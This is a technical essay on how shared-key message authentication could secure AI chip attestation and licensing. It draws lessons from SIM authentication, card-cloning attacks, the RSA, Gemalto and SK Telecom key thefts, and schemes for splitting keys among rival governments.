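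The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that the service became operational in July 2025, and that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports it. Galileo shows that TESLA works on a large scale. It also shows that a system can use MACs for nearly every message and still depend on a public-key signature at the start. A GPU could avoid that signature if the factory stored *K*₀ in it.

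A record can also convince several parties if each holds a different secret and none knows all the secrets needed to check it. Simmons gives a small example in which a sender reports the result of a coin toss using one of eight possible messages. The receiver secretly chooses two messages to accept as heads and two as tails, and tells an arbiter which they are. The arbiter picks one from each pair and tells the sender to use those. To frame the sender, the receiver must guess which message of a pair the arbiter picked, and has a 50% chance of guessing right. To send a message it can later disown, the sender must find one that the receiver will accept but the arbiter didn't pick, and its chance is also 50%. In larger versions, cheating is much less likely to succeed.

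Unconditionally secure signatures apply the same principle to a group of verifiers, and they remain secure however powerful the attacker's computer is. *Unconditionally secure digital signatures implemented in an 8-user quantum network* (Pelet, Puthoor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with one signer and seven recipients. The signer gives each recipient seven sets of secret keys. Each recipient keeps one set, chosen at random, and secretly sends one of the remaining six to each of the other recipients. To sign a message, the signer computes a tag with every key it gave out, and each recipient checks the tags whose keys it now has.

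A recipient can't forge a signature because it lacks most of the other recipients' keys. The signer has all the keys but doesn't know who ended up with which, so it can't easily make a signature that one recipient will accept and another will reject. The first recipient also applies a stricter test, allowing fewer than 0.5% of the tags in a set to be wrong while the next allows about 25%, so small differences between their keys don't matter. *Unconditionally Secure Quantum Signatures* (2015) makes a similar point about an earlier scheme, whose signatures are transferable because participants don't know one another's verification keys.

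The method needs a lot of secret data. Pelet and colleagues used 906 keys per set to keep the chance of repudiation down to one in ten billion. They report needing about 15,000 secret bits to sign a single bit, but their formula gives about 45,000. The computation is less of a problem. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) tests a version in which several signers must cooperate. With 20 recipients and a trusted dealer to hand out the keys, a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, took about 46 milliseconds to compute one signer's share and 145 to verify a signature. Without the dealer, verification took up to two seconds. The tests used only 100 keys per set, though, and a very short message.

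For a treaty with five verifying governments and 900 keys per set, each record would need 22,500 tags, which would take up 180 kilobytes at 64 bits per tag. Each tag also needs a fresh 128-bit secret, so a GPU that sent one short record a day for five years would use up about 660 megabytes of secrets, far more than anyone would put in fuses.

A designer willing to rely on HMAC could replace the single-use secrets with 22,500 ordinary keys, which would take up 720 kilobytes and could authenticate any number of records. The scheme would lose its security against attackers with unlimited computing power, which chip governance probably doesn't need, and could still convince several governments. But a dishonest signer could send slightly faulty records, see which governments objected, and gradually learn which keys each one had. Giving each government a single key of its own would be far simpler,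 though one government's successful check would then prove nothing to the others.

The political problems may be harder to solve than the storage problem. Pelet and colleagues note that no such protocol can be secure if more than half of the participants are dishonest, and the settings they used tolerated only one dishonest recipient in seven. If State A and its allies made up most of the verifiers, State B could accuse them of forging the record together. A court or government that wasn't enrolled at the start would have no keys and would have to ask those that did. *Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes Revisited* (Swanson and Stinson, 2011) therefore defines non-repudiation for these schemes in terms of a procedure for resolving disputes. The states would have to agree on that procedure before anyone made an accusation.

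## SIM cards and mobile networks as a precedent

Mobile phone networks are the largest system that authenticates chips with shared keys. Since the early 1990s, operators have put a secret key in every SIM card and kept a copy, and billions of cards now work this way. An operator can let a foreign network check its cards without revealing their keys. A chip regulator would need something similar if it wanted another country's inspectors to check GPUs on its behalf.

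### How a SIM and its operator authenticate each other

The protocol is called Authentication and Key Agreement (AKA). Its 3G version appears in 3GPP's *TS 33.102* (2022), a specification from the partnership of standards bodies that sets the rules for mobile networks, and the 4G and 5G versions build on it. The SIM and its home operator share a key *K*, and each keeps a counter. To prepare one authentication, the operator picks a random challenge, RAND, and a new sequence number, SQN. It then computes five values with functions that all use *K*:

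| Value | How the operator computes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | f1(SQN ‖ RAND ‖ AMF) | Proves that the challenge came from the home operator |
| XRES | f2(RAND) | The answer that the SIM should give |
| CK | f3(RAND) | Session key for encryption |
| IK | f4(RAND) | Session key for authenticating later messages |
| AK | f5(RAND) | Hides the sequence number, which could help someone track the phone |

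AMF is a 16-bit field that can carry instructions to the card. The operator combines some of these values into a network authentication token:

AUTN = (SQN ⊕ AK) ‖ AMF ‖ MAC

RAND, XRES, CK, IK and AUTN together make up an authentication vector. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The network sends RAND and AUTN to the phone, which passes them to the SIM.
2. The SIM computes AK, recovers SQN, and recomputes the MAC. If the MAC is wrong, the SIM refuses to answer the challenge.
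3. The SIM checks that the sequence number is fresh. If it isn't, the SIM sends back its own counter, in a protected form, so that the operator can resynchronize.
4. The SIM computes its answer, RES = f2(RAND), along with the two session keys.
5. The network compares RES with XRES.

RES is a simple form of attestation that covers only the card's identity. AUTN is closer to a license, because it is a message from an authority that the chip checks with a shared key. Its sequence number prevents replays, so the SIM doesn't have to send a nonce first. In the older 2G system, the operator supplied challenges, expected answers and encryption keys, as itecspec's *D.3 Subscriber identity authentication* describes. It supplied no AUTN, so a 2G phone couldn't tell a real network from a fake one.

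3GPP lets each operator choose its own functions f1 to f5, because only the home operator and its own cards compute them. 3GPP's *TS 35.205* (2025) gives an example set called Milenage, based on the cipher that became AES. Milenage encrypts the challenge, combines the result with a different constant for each function, and encrypts again. TUAK, the other example set, uses a hash function.

TUAK accepts 256-bit keys, but the original Milenage takes only 128-bit ones. In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a 256-bit version of Milenage, partly so that operators could still choose between two very different designs. ETSI's *Specification of the MILENAGE-256 algorithm set* (2026) calls for functions that should stay secure for at least 20 years, even against quantum computers. In an accompanying evaluation, ETSI doesn't consider Grover's algorithm a relevant threat to 256-bit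 keys. The challenge is still limited to 128 bits, and ETSI recommends raising that limit in a later release.

### Roaming without sharing the key

When a German subscriber lands in Japan, the Japanese network requests authentication vectors from the German operator. In 3G, it can receive a batch and use one for each authentication. It only has to compare the SIM's response with XRES, so it needs neither *K* nor the functions. If the German operator switches to different functions, the Japanese network doesn't have to change anything.

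The Japanese network could still misuse the vectors it holds. It has the expected answers, so it could claim that the subscriber had answered even if the subscriber was somewhere else. CableLabs, a research organization for the cable industry, notes that before 5G the visited network alone decided whether authentication had succeeded. A dishonest network could therefore charge the home operator for a subscriber who had never visited.

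The 5G version of AKA, described in 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), gives the home operator the final decision. The home operator keeps the expected answer and sends the visited network only a hash of it. The visited network hashes the SIM's answer, compares the two hashes, and forwards the answer to the home operator, which checks it before releasing a session key. The visited network can't work out the answer from the hash, so forwarding the right one shows that the SIM responded. The answer also depends on the visited network's name, which stops one network from posing as another.

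3GPP warns that authentication can't prevent this kind of fraud by itself. The home operator also has to use the result, for example by refusing to register a subscriber with a foreign network that hasn't recently authenticated them. It can apply stricter rules to networks it trusts less. The drawback of this added control is that the home operator must be reachable for every authentication, because 5G AKA doesn't let a visited network collect vectors in advance.

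### COMP128 and card cloning

2G also let operators choose their own algorithm, but many used an example algorithm called COMP128, whose design the industry kept secret. By 1998 researchers had reconstructed and broken it. *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm* (Goldberg, 1998) reports that about 80 million phones used the 2G standard that year and that most of them relied on COMP128.

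COMP128 mixes its inputs too slowly. At an early stage, the algorithm has mixed two bytes of the key with only two bytes of the challenge, and it compresses the result to 28 bits. An attacker can vary those two challenge bytes until two different challenges produce the same answer, which takes roughly 22,000 tries. The attacker then tests which of the 65,536 possible values for the two key bytes would produce the match. Doing this for each of the eight pairs of key bytes recovers the full 16-byte key.

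*Re: TIME Magazine on GSM cell phone crack* (Bogk, 1998) quotes a message from Ian Goldberg, one of the researchers, who estimated that the attack needed about 175,000 challenges. At 6.25 challenges per second, that took a little under eight hours with the card in a reader. The attacker could then clone the card. Every card that used COMP128 had the same weakness, but each had its own key, so an attacker had to repeat the work for each one.

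Operators were slow to replace the cards. In *A3/A8 & COMP128*, Brumley (2004) mentions the high cost of updating SIMs worldwide and notes that the designs of the next two versions of COMP128 were also secret. Better algorithms haven't ended attacks on the cards. In 2015 Junrong Liu and colleagues used power measurements to extract the secrets from commercial 3G and 4G cards that ran Milenage. ETSI concluded that no general algorithm design could prevent such attacks by itself, so the card's hardware and software have to protect against them.

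### Where mobile networks use public keys

Many phones now have an eSIM, a subscription that the user downloads instead of inserting a card. The download, called a profile, contains *K* and goes into a secure chip called an eUICC. Before sending a profile, the operator's server checks the eUICC's certificate and encrypts the profile so that only that chip can read it. Authentication still uses a shared key, but delivering the key depends on elliptic-curve cryptography.

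In 2025 the research lab Security Explorations described in *eSIM security* how it had extracted the private key behind the certificate of an eUICC running software from the company Kigen. The researchers used publicly known keys from a test profile to load a malicious program, which exploited a flaw in Java Card, the platform that runs small programs on such chips. With the extracted key, a computer could pose as a certified eUICC and download readable profiles from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. The researchers used only profiles they had bought, and believe an attacker couldn't download profiles that other users had already installed.

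They also put one Orange Poland profile on two cards in separate phones. When they switched on the second phone, it began receiving the subscriber's calls and messages, and the first phone stopped receiving them without any visible warning.

Kigen's *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) says that an attacker needs physical access and publicly known keys, and that Kigen has distributed a patch. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, told Security Explorations that it had made the test profile's keys confidential and different for each profile. But Security Explorations argues that the flaw in Java Card matters more than the test profile, and says it can't rule out a remote attack by someone who knows the necessary keys. Revoking the affected certificates would also be difficult, because Kigen would have to issue millions of new ones.

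The attack obtained shared keys without breaking AKA, because servers would send them to any chip with a valid certificate. A regulator could avoid this by loading each GPU's shared key at the factory. If it had to deliver keys later, it should send each GPU only its own, so that an attacker who extracted one GPU's private key couldn't get the other GPUs' shared keys.

5G also uses public-key encryption to hide a subscriber's permanent identity. The phone encrypts it with the home operator's public key, and the operator decrypts it to find out which *K* to use. Someone who could break elliptic-curve cryptography could learn who was connecting and track them, but couldn't answer the challenge without *K*. eSIMs are at greater risk because an attacker who had recorded a profile download might be able to decrypt it and obtain *K*. A GPU with a factory-installed key could avoid both problems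 if it sent its serial number unencrypted.

### How far the analogy extends to AI chips

Mobile networks show that organizations can issue and use shared keys for billions of chips, although attackers have stolen keys in bulk from the card maker Gemalto and the operator SK Telecom. Mobile networks are much weaker evidence that shared keys would work against a chip owner who wants to cheat.

Most subscribers want the network to recognize their SIM, because their phone gets no service otherwise. They may also notice missing calls and complain if someone clones it. A smuggler, however, wants the regulator to lose track of a GPU, and won't report a key they copied themselves. Licensing gives the owner a reason to cooperate, because the GPU stops working without a new license. But an owner who has extracted the key can forge licenses and keep using the GPU, since it does its work locally. A cloned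 SIM still needs an operator to carry its calls, and the operator can block it.

A SIM also doesn't prove where it is. Fraudsters keep racks of SIMs in one place and use radio equipment somewhere else to forward the network's challenges to them over the internet. A smuggler could relay a regulator's challenges to a distant GPU in the same way, so the regulator would still have to time the replies.

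Replacing a SIM costs far less than replacing an accelerator, and operators still hesitated to replace theirs. The designer of an AI chip should therefore include a spare algorithm and key from the start. 3GPP suggests that operators can use the AMF field to tell a card which algorithm and key they used for an authentication vector, so that they can switch after a disaster. A GPU could have one key for HMAC and another for an AES-based MAC, and the authority could switch from one to the other without opening the chip. The GPU should then permanently disable the old key so that an attacker can't keep using it.

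The biggest difference between mobile networks and AI chip verification is how much the parties trust each other. 3GPP's 3G design assumes that the user trusts the home operator and that the home operator trusts the visited network to protect the vectors. Contracts support that trust, and an operator can end a roaming agreement if a partner cheats. Rival governments have no equivalent of the home operator. Vectors limit what an inspector learns, but whoever holds *K* can still impersonate the chip.

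Welte (2025), in *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard*, points out that a traditional SIM had a single issuer, which controlled the programs on it and had every reason to check them. An eUICC, the chip used for eSIMs, can run programs from many operators, each of which may face pressure from its own government, so it is no longer safe to assume that they all check their programs. If rival states could each install a monitoring program on a GPU, the chip would have to protect every program from the others.

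Finally, phones are usually online, while a data center may be isolated for security. The 5G check would need changes to work in an isolated data center, because the home operator has to take part each time. The older practice of supplying vectors in batches would suit it better.

### An inspector with 1,000 vectors per chip

Suppose an American authority holds the keys for 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia, some of them in data centers with no internet connection. It gives a Malaysian inspector 1,000 vectors for each GPU. At 80 bytes per vector, the set takes up 800 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The vectors would last 2.7 years with one check per GPU per day, or about six weeks with one per hour.

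A SIM's answer depends only on *K* and the challenge, so a GPU that copied the protocol exactly would prove nothing about its firmware or usage. The session key IK can fix this. The inspector sends a vector's RAND and AUTN together with a nonce, and the GPU returns its identity and state with a tag:

tag = HMAC(IK, nonce ‖ identity ‖ state)

The inspector has the same IK, so it can check the tag without contacting the authority. It could also forge reports with the 1,000 session keys it holds for that GPU, but it couldn't forge the GPU's reports to any other inspector.

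The authority could instead borrow the 5G method and give the inspector only hashes of the expected answers. The inspector couldn't invent an answer, and could later send the GPU's real answers to the authority as evidence that it had done the checks. For the answer to cover firmware, the GPU would have to include its firmware hash in the calculation, and the authority would need to prepare a separate hash for each approved version. This method couldn't cover usage, because the authority can't predict it.

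| What the inspector receives with each challenge | What it can check offline | What it could forge | What the owner gains if RAND and AUTN leak early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | Identity and approved firmware | Answers to its own challenges | Can record the answers in advance |
| Hash of expected answer | Identity and approved firmware | Nothing until the GPU answers | Can record the answers in advance |
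| Session key, used with a new nonce | Identity, firmware and usage | Reports made with its own session keys | Nothing, if the session key stays secret |

The last column matters because the challenges exist long before the inspector uses them. If the inspector held only expected answers or their hashes, an owner who obtained the challenges early could record the GPU's answers and replay them after smuggling it abroad, as with predictable nonces. The inspector can prevent this by choosing a nonce during the check. Hashing the expected answers doesn't help, because the recorded answers are genuine.

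The inspector also has to use the vectors in order. In 3GPP's example scheme, the card has 32 slots and stores the highest sequence number it has accepted in each. All the vectors in a batch share a slot, so if the inspector skipped ahead to vector 700, the GPU would then reject the first 699. The authority normally assigns slots to batches in rotation, so the 32nd batch after the inspector's would use the same slot. Once the GPU accepted a vector from that batch, it would reject the inspector's remaining vectors. Reserving a slot for each inspector would prevent this, and would allow up to 31 inspectors with one slot left for the authority.

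Making old vectors expire is harder. A SIM can reject a vector that is too old, but it has no clock of its own, so it measures a vector's age by comparing its sequence number with the highest the SIM has accepted in any slot. If only the inspector contacts an isolated GPU, the GPU's highest accepted number never gets ahead of the inspector's next vector, so the inspector's vectors never expire. To cancel them, the authority would have to send the GPU a newer vector for the same slot.

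This would be a serious problem if each AUTN also served as a license for a day's operation. If Malaysia broke with the authority just after receiving the vectors, it could keep the GPUs running for 2.7 years. Supplying 30 vectors at a time would reduce that to a month, but someone would have to deliver new ones every month.

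## Thefts from central key databases

The authority that prepares an inspector's vectors must store either every chip's key or a master key from which it can derive them. The keys of ten million chips fill 320 megabytes, which someone could copy over a 100-megabit connection in about 26 seconds. A master key is only 32 bytes, which someone could copy by hand. If machine time costs about $1,000 per key, as it might for the RP2350 microcontroller, reading the same ten million keys out of the chips would cost about $10 billion. It would also destroy every chip.

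Copying the file leaves no trace on the chips, which keep answering as before. The verifier may not learn of the theft for years. When it does, it can't tell which reports received since the theft came from the chips and which came from the thief.

### RSA SecurID, 2011

SecurID, RSA Security's best-known product in 2011, used shared keys rather than the public-key RSA algorithm. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (Bellovin, 2011) describes a SecurID token as a display, a clock and a secret key in a tamper-resistant case. Every 30 to 60 seconds, the token shows a new number computed from the key and the time. An employee logging in types this number and usually a PIN. The employer's server looks up the token's key and repeats the calculation.

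RSA had its own store of secret SecurID data. Two former executives describe the theft in Cybereason's podcast *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 1* and its sequel. The intruders hacked a recruiting partner and used it to send RSA a spreadsheet that installed a remote-control program when opened. In mid-March an employee noticed unusual data leaving RSA's servers and shut down production, but the intruders had already taken about half of the SecurID file. RSA announced the theft on March 17, within days of discovering it.

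Someone with a token's key, which RSA called a seed, can compute the token's number for any moment. They still need the victim's PIN and have to know which token the victim carries. A thief with all the seeds could identify the token by seeing the victim type two six-digit numbers and testing them against every seed. Of the roughly 40 million tokens RSA had shipped, about 40 would match the first number by chance, and the second number would almost always leave only the right one. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* nonetheless presents identifying the token as the hard part, because RSA had shipped so many. A thief with a database of AI chip keys could skip this step, because a chip sends its serial number with every answer.

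In May, intruders broke into the network of Lockheed Martin, a US defense contractor. The company told reporters that the RSA theft was "a direct contributing factor", according to The Register (2011). Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before the intruders reached important data, and it began replacing 45,000 tokens. Threatpost (2011) quotes a letter in which Art Coviello, RSA's chairman, confirmed that the attackers had used information taken from RSA. He also offered replacement tokens to many corporate customers.

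RSA didn't say exactly what it had lost. In *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 2*, Sam Curry, a former RSA executive, says that the stolen file was encrypted and that the thieves probably never had the key. He infers this from a second, failed attack five weeks after the first, in which they seemed to be looking for that key. His account is hard to reconcile with the letter about Lockheed Martin. In his *Written Testimony* to Congress that October, Coviello (2011) also acknowledged one attack in which the stolen information had reportedly been a factor. Whichever account is right, customers couldn't wait to find out and had to act as if the thieves had the seeds.

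EMC, which owned RSA, spent $66.3 million on helping customers between April and June and held a reserve of $81.3 million for that work at the end of June, according to Computerworld Australia (2011).

### Gemalto, 2010 and 2011

Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, wrote a secret key into each card and sent a copy to the phone company, so the keys could be stolen either from Gemalto or in transit.

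In February 2015 The Intercept published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The agencies searched the emails of people who worked for SIM makers and phone companies, some of whom sent files of keys with weak encryption or none. In one two-week period, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys. By June 2010 GCHQ had collected 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia. GCHQ claimed on one slide that it had planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers and believed it had "their entire network".

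An agency that has a card's key can decrypt calls it has recorded, including old ones, without the phone company's help and without leaving a trace.

Gemalto published its own findings six days after the report. It had noticed two sophisticated attacks in 2010 but hadn't known who was behind them, and now thought the agencies probably were. But it said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which were separate from the systems that held keys, and that a massive theft could not have happened. By 2010 it was already sending most keys through a secure transfer system. It had never supplied the Somali company in the documents, and the agencies had failed to get keys from Pakistani companies that used the secure system.

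The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The published documents give numbers for keys that the agencies intercepted in transit, but none for keys taken from inside Gemalto. The claim about the entire network comes from an internal slide, which states it as a belief. Gemalto's denial is not strong evidence, since six days is very little time to investigate skilled intruders who had been there more than four years earlier.

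Gemalto also said that stolen keys would expose only calls on 2G networks. This is doubtful, because anyone who has the SIM's key and overhears the challenge can also compute 3G session keys, unless the phone company's functions use another secret. No phone company appears to have recalled its cards, so any stolen keys would have worked until customers happened to replace their SIMs.

### SK Telecom, 2025

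Attackers stole subscribers' SIM keys from the authentication server of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports the findings of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The company had stored 26,144,363 SIM keys without encryption, although it knew that LG Uplus had encrypted its keys since 2011 and KT since 2014. At 16 bytes each, the keys would fill only about 420 megabytes.

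The intruders got in on August 6, 2021, through a management server connected to the internet, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). That server held unencrypted passwords for the authentication server. The intruders also exploited an operating system flaw for which a patch had been available since October 2016. SK Telecom missed a chance to catch them in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally and staff checked only one of six logs. Checking the other five would have revealed malware on the authentication server.

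On April 18, 2025, intruders copied 9.82 gigabytes of SK Telecom's data on 23,244,649 users. Financial News' *"SKT Security, Frustratingly Lax"* (2025) reports that the data included the SIM's key and an operator value called OPc, the two secrets needed to clone a card. SK Telecom disclosed the theft that month, but the intruders had been in its systems for three years and eight months. Investigators can't rule out earlier leaks, because no logs exist for about two and a half years of that period. MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025) reports that the company also broke an order to preserve forensic data.

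If someone had a copy of an AI chip database for about 1,350 days, and ten million chips reported daily, about 13.5 billion reports would be open to doubt.

The government found no sign that anyone had used the keys to clone cards. SK Telecom offered every customer a new SIM, which *Mind the SIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the most fundamental of the company's three remedies. The other two were stopgaps that did not change the stolen keys. One blocked a SIM from working in an unregistered phone, and the other looked for suspicious login attempts. Nine of the 17 SK Telecom customers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had replaced their SIMs.

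SK Telecom also waived cancellation fees and has cited 1.2 trillion won in security spending, according to KBS World's *SK Telecom Files Administrative Suit Challenging Record Fines over Data Breach* (2026). The share of its customers leaving each month fell from 1.6% just after the theft to half that a year later (Ahn, 2026, *SKT's "Year of Restoring Trust"*).

The commission's fine of 134.8 billion won against SKT was its largest until June 2026, when it fined the online retailer Coupang about 423 billion won (The Korea Times, 2026, *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine*). The theft of keys was a major factor in the SKT decision. In July 2026 the commission fined KT only 54 billion won for a different breach, although criminals had taken about 240 million won from 368 KT customers. An official explained that the KT breach leaked far fewer people's data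 and no authentication secrets (Ahn, 2026, *SKT 134.8 Billion, KT 54 Billion*).

SK Telecom sued in January 2026 to overturn its fine, and the Seoul Administrative Court held the first hearing on September 17. *SKT Says Cloned-SIM Test Differed From Real Use* (Cho, 2026) reports that the two sides argued about an experiment in which a SIM cloned from the leaked data connected to the network. SK Telecom says that a clone can't connect while the customer's own phone is on, and suspects that the testers had put the original phone in airplane mode. The commission replied that it had also considered the number of people affected. The judges asked both sides for technical evidence, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

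Even if SK Telecom's defense is true, it would do little to reassure a chip regulator, because it relies on the real phone being on. A smuggler who copied a GPU's key could switch the GPU off.

### The copies an AI chip's key would leave behind

| Case | Where the keys were | Keys at risk | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | The maker's own store | Up to 40 million, if the thieves could decrypt them | Noticed while the data was leaving |
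| Gemalto | Emails and file transfers to phone companies | At least 300,000 from all suppliers, according to GCHQ | Nearly five years, through a leak |
| SK Telecom | The live authentication server | 26 million | Over three and a half years after the intruders got in |

In each of these cases, the attackers looked for places where an organization had kept or sent a second copy of the keys. They did not have to break a cipher or open a token or SIM card. A shared-key scheme for AI chips could have copies in all the same places, and more inside the factories.

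A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the accelerators that Nvidia designs. The foundry tests each chip while it is still part of a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins the working chips to their memory, and someone tests the finished package before another company mounts it on a circuit board. A machine could write the key into the fuses during either test.

Writing the secret key at the wafer stage would give a chip an identity before anyone could steal the chip from the packaging plant. But the factory would also create keys for chips that later fail, and would have to match each key to a serial number that the package may not have yet. Writing the key at the final test would keep the records simpler, but that test may take place in another company's plant or another country.

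The test equipment would handle the key in readable form whether the factory loaded it into the chip or the chip generated it. The factory can't encrypt a key that it sends to a chip with no earlier key to decrypt it, and a key built into the chip's layout would be the same in every chip. A chip that generated its own key could output it once, after which the factory would blow a fuse to close that path. An HSM next to the test machine could encrypt the key immediately, using an AES key that the authority had delivered in person. That would avoid the weak transfers that GCHQ exploited and wouldn't rely on elliptic curves, but a dishonest engineer could still record the keys as they left the chips.

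The manufacturer might want to keep a copy of the key database to test returned chips. The authority would need backups, because it could not license any chip if it lost its only copy. Bellovin saw the same temptation with SecurID. Customers who lost their database would be locked out, so they might want RSA to keep a spare. He argued that such copies should be offline, encrypted and under strong physical protection. He also pointed out that master secrets are harder to keep offline, because some customer always needs one.

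### Replacing a stolen key

SK Telecom could replace a stolen key by replacing the SIM, but a GPU's key is stored in fuses that nobody can reset. The authority can't safely send a new key encrypted under the old one, because the thief could decrypt it.

The chip therefore needs a secret that the thief didn't get. The factory could fuse four spare 256-bit keys into each chip, which would take 128 bytes. After a theft, the authority would send the command "switch to key 2", with a tag computed under key 2. Someone who had stolen only key 1 couldn't forge this command. The chip would check the tag and blow a fuse to disable key 1. The spare keys must be kept in a separate offline store, or the thief would take them along with the first set. They wouldn't protect against someone who copied all the keys at the factory.

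Recovery is easier in attestation than in licensing. In attestation, the verifier can refuse key 1 as soon as it learns of the theft, and any chip that doesn't switch will fail its next check. In licensing, the chip controls which key is accepted. A smuggler with a stolen key would never deliver the message to switch, so the chip would keep accepting forged licenses.

To prevent this, the chip could retire its keys automatically. Suppose the hardware allows no more than a month of operation per license and disables each key after 12 licenses. A stolen key would then allow at most a year of operation. A chip with a ten-year life would need ten keys, or 320 bytes of fuses, plus a few spare keys in case restarts used up extra licenses.

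### Signing authorities can lose keys too

Public-key systems also have secrets worth stealing. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed certificates for websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates. The company was bankrupt within weeks of the discovery. A thief who stole the private key that signs AI chip licenses could license every chip, just as they could with the master key of a shared-key system. Recovery would be no easier, because the matching public key would be in the chips' fuses.

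A signing key is still easier to guard than a central key database. Factories write only the public key into the chips, so the signing key never has to enter a factory and can stay inside a few HSMs that one organization controls.

The difference is larger in attestation. If each chip generates its own private key and never releases it, the verifier's database contains only public keys. The verifier has to prevent anyone from altering the list, but could publish it. The manufacturer would still have a key for signing certificates. A thief could use that key to certify chips that don't exist, but a verifier that checked the published list would reject them.

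If elliptic curves fail, though, a published list of elliptic-curve public keys will be as useful to an attacker as SK Telecom's database was.

### Protecting the database

Encrypting the stored keys, as LG Uplus and KT did, helps only if the decryption key is stored somewhere else. It is usually kept in an HSM. The server sends the HSM each chip's encrypted key with the message and tag, and the HSM reports only whether the tag is valid. An intruder who copied the server's files would get nothing usable. If ten million chips each attested once a day, the HSM would need to do only about 116 checks per second.

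An intruder who controls the server can still send requests to the HSM. This does little harm in attestation if the HSM only checks tags, but for licensing the HSM has to generate them. If ten million chips each need one license a month, the HSM has to issue about four per second. With a limit of five per second, an intruder could get roughly 100,000 forged licenses a day on top of the legitimate ones, each valid for at most a month, until the authority removed the intruder. A thief with the unencrypted keys could license all ten million chips without any further access to the server.

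If the authority also used a separate master key for each of 200 batches of 50,000 chips, stealing one key would expose only 0.5% of the chips. But this works only if the master keys are in different HSMs with different administrators, because someone who got into a room containing all the keys could steal them all. The authority could also divide its keys among several governments, which the next section covers.

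Bellovin suspected that the greatest risk to SecurID was the ordinary software that adds users, makes backups and synchronizes copies, rather than its cryptography or key generation. An attacker who got into that software could steal existing keys or insert new ones. A chip authority would need similar software to register new GPUs, and an inserted key would let a smuggler's computer pass as a GPU that was never made. The authority should therefore compare its database regularly with the factories' production records.

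## Splitting the keys among rival governments

Suppose the United States, China and India agree to limit large training runs and to check one another's AI chips. None of them will let another hold the keys alone, because that government could forge reports that a rival had broken the limit, write licenses for its own secret data centers, or refuse to license anyone else's chips. They could give the keys to a neutral organization, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust with that authority.

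Public-key signatures would make the keys much easier to divide. All three governments could check a chip's reports with the same public key, and a chip could store three public keys and require two valid signatures on each license. With shared keys, the governments must divide secrets without making the checks too cumbersome to use.

However the governments divide the keys, each chip still needs its own set.

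### Splitting a single key

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to split a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reveal it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. If any two of three pieces should be enough, the pieces are points on a line. Suppose the key is 7, and every result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever splits the key picks a random slope, say 3, and computes 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The United States gets 10, China gets 2 (the remainder of 13), and India gets 5 (the remainder of 16).

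The United States and China can subtract their pieces to find the line's slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the United States' piece to get the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The United States alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each of the 11 possible keys, so this piece rules out none of them. Larger groups use curves instead of lines. If a key takes any five of nine pieces to recover, its owners can still recover it after losing any four, and a thief who steals any four cannot.

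Shamir had in mind groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes these governments well. But computing an HMAC tag the ordinary way requires the whole key. In Shamir's example, executives insert cards into a machine that signs company checks. The machine assembles a temporary copy of the key from three cards and later destroys it. Governments would have to trust whoever ran such a machine not to keep the copy. An operator that kept it could use the key without the others from then on, and they might never find out.

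Shamir's method therefore suits backups better than daily checks. The governments can also replace the pieces without changing the key, by choosing a new line that starts from the same number. A thief who stole one piece before the replacement and another after it couldn't combine them.

### A tag that takes two governments to check

To avoid assembling a key at all, the chip can hold three keys and combine three tags by exclusive-or:

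tag = HMAC(*k*₁, *m*) ⊕ HMAC(*k*₂, *m*) ⊕ HMAC(*k*₃, *m*)

Each government gets two of the three keys. The United States lacks *k*₁, China lacks *k*₂ and India lacks *k*₃. No government can compute the tag alone, but any two have all three keys between them. *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions* (Micali and Sidney, 1995) describes the general version.

When a report arrives, the United States computes the tags under *k*₂ and *k*₃ and removes them from the chip's tag by exclusive-or. If the report is genuine, what remains is HMAC(*k*₁, *m*). The United States sends this and the report to India, which has *k*₁ and answers only yes or no. India shouldn't send back its own value of HMAC(*k*₁, *m*), because the United States could then obtain a valid tag for an invented report by asking India to check it.

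Any two governments can still forge a report together. If the United States and India accuse China, China can reply that they forged the logs together. India could also falsely say that a genuine report failed verification. The United States could ask China, which also has *k*₁, but if India and China disagreed, it couldn't tell which was lying. Micali and Sidney offer two remedies. One gives each key to enough parties that the honest holders always outnumber the liars, which requires more parties or more keys. The other has each party prove that its answer is right without revealing the key, but that proof relies on digital signatures, which this arrangement was supposed to avoid.

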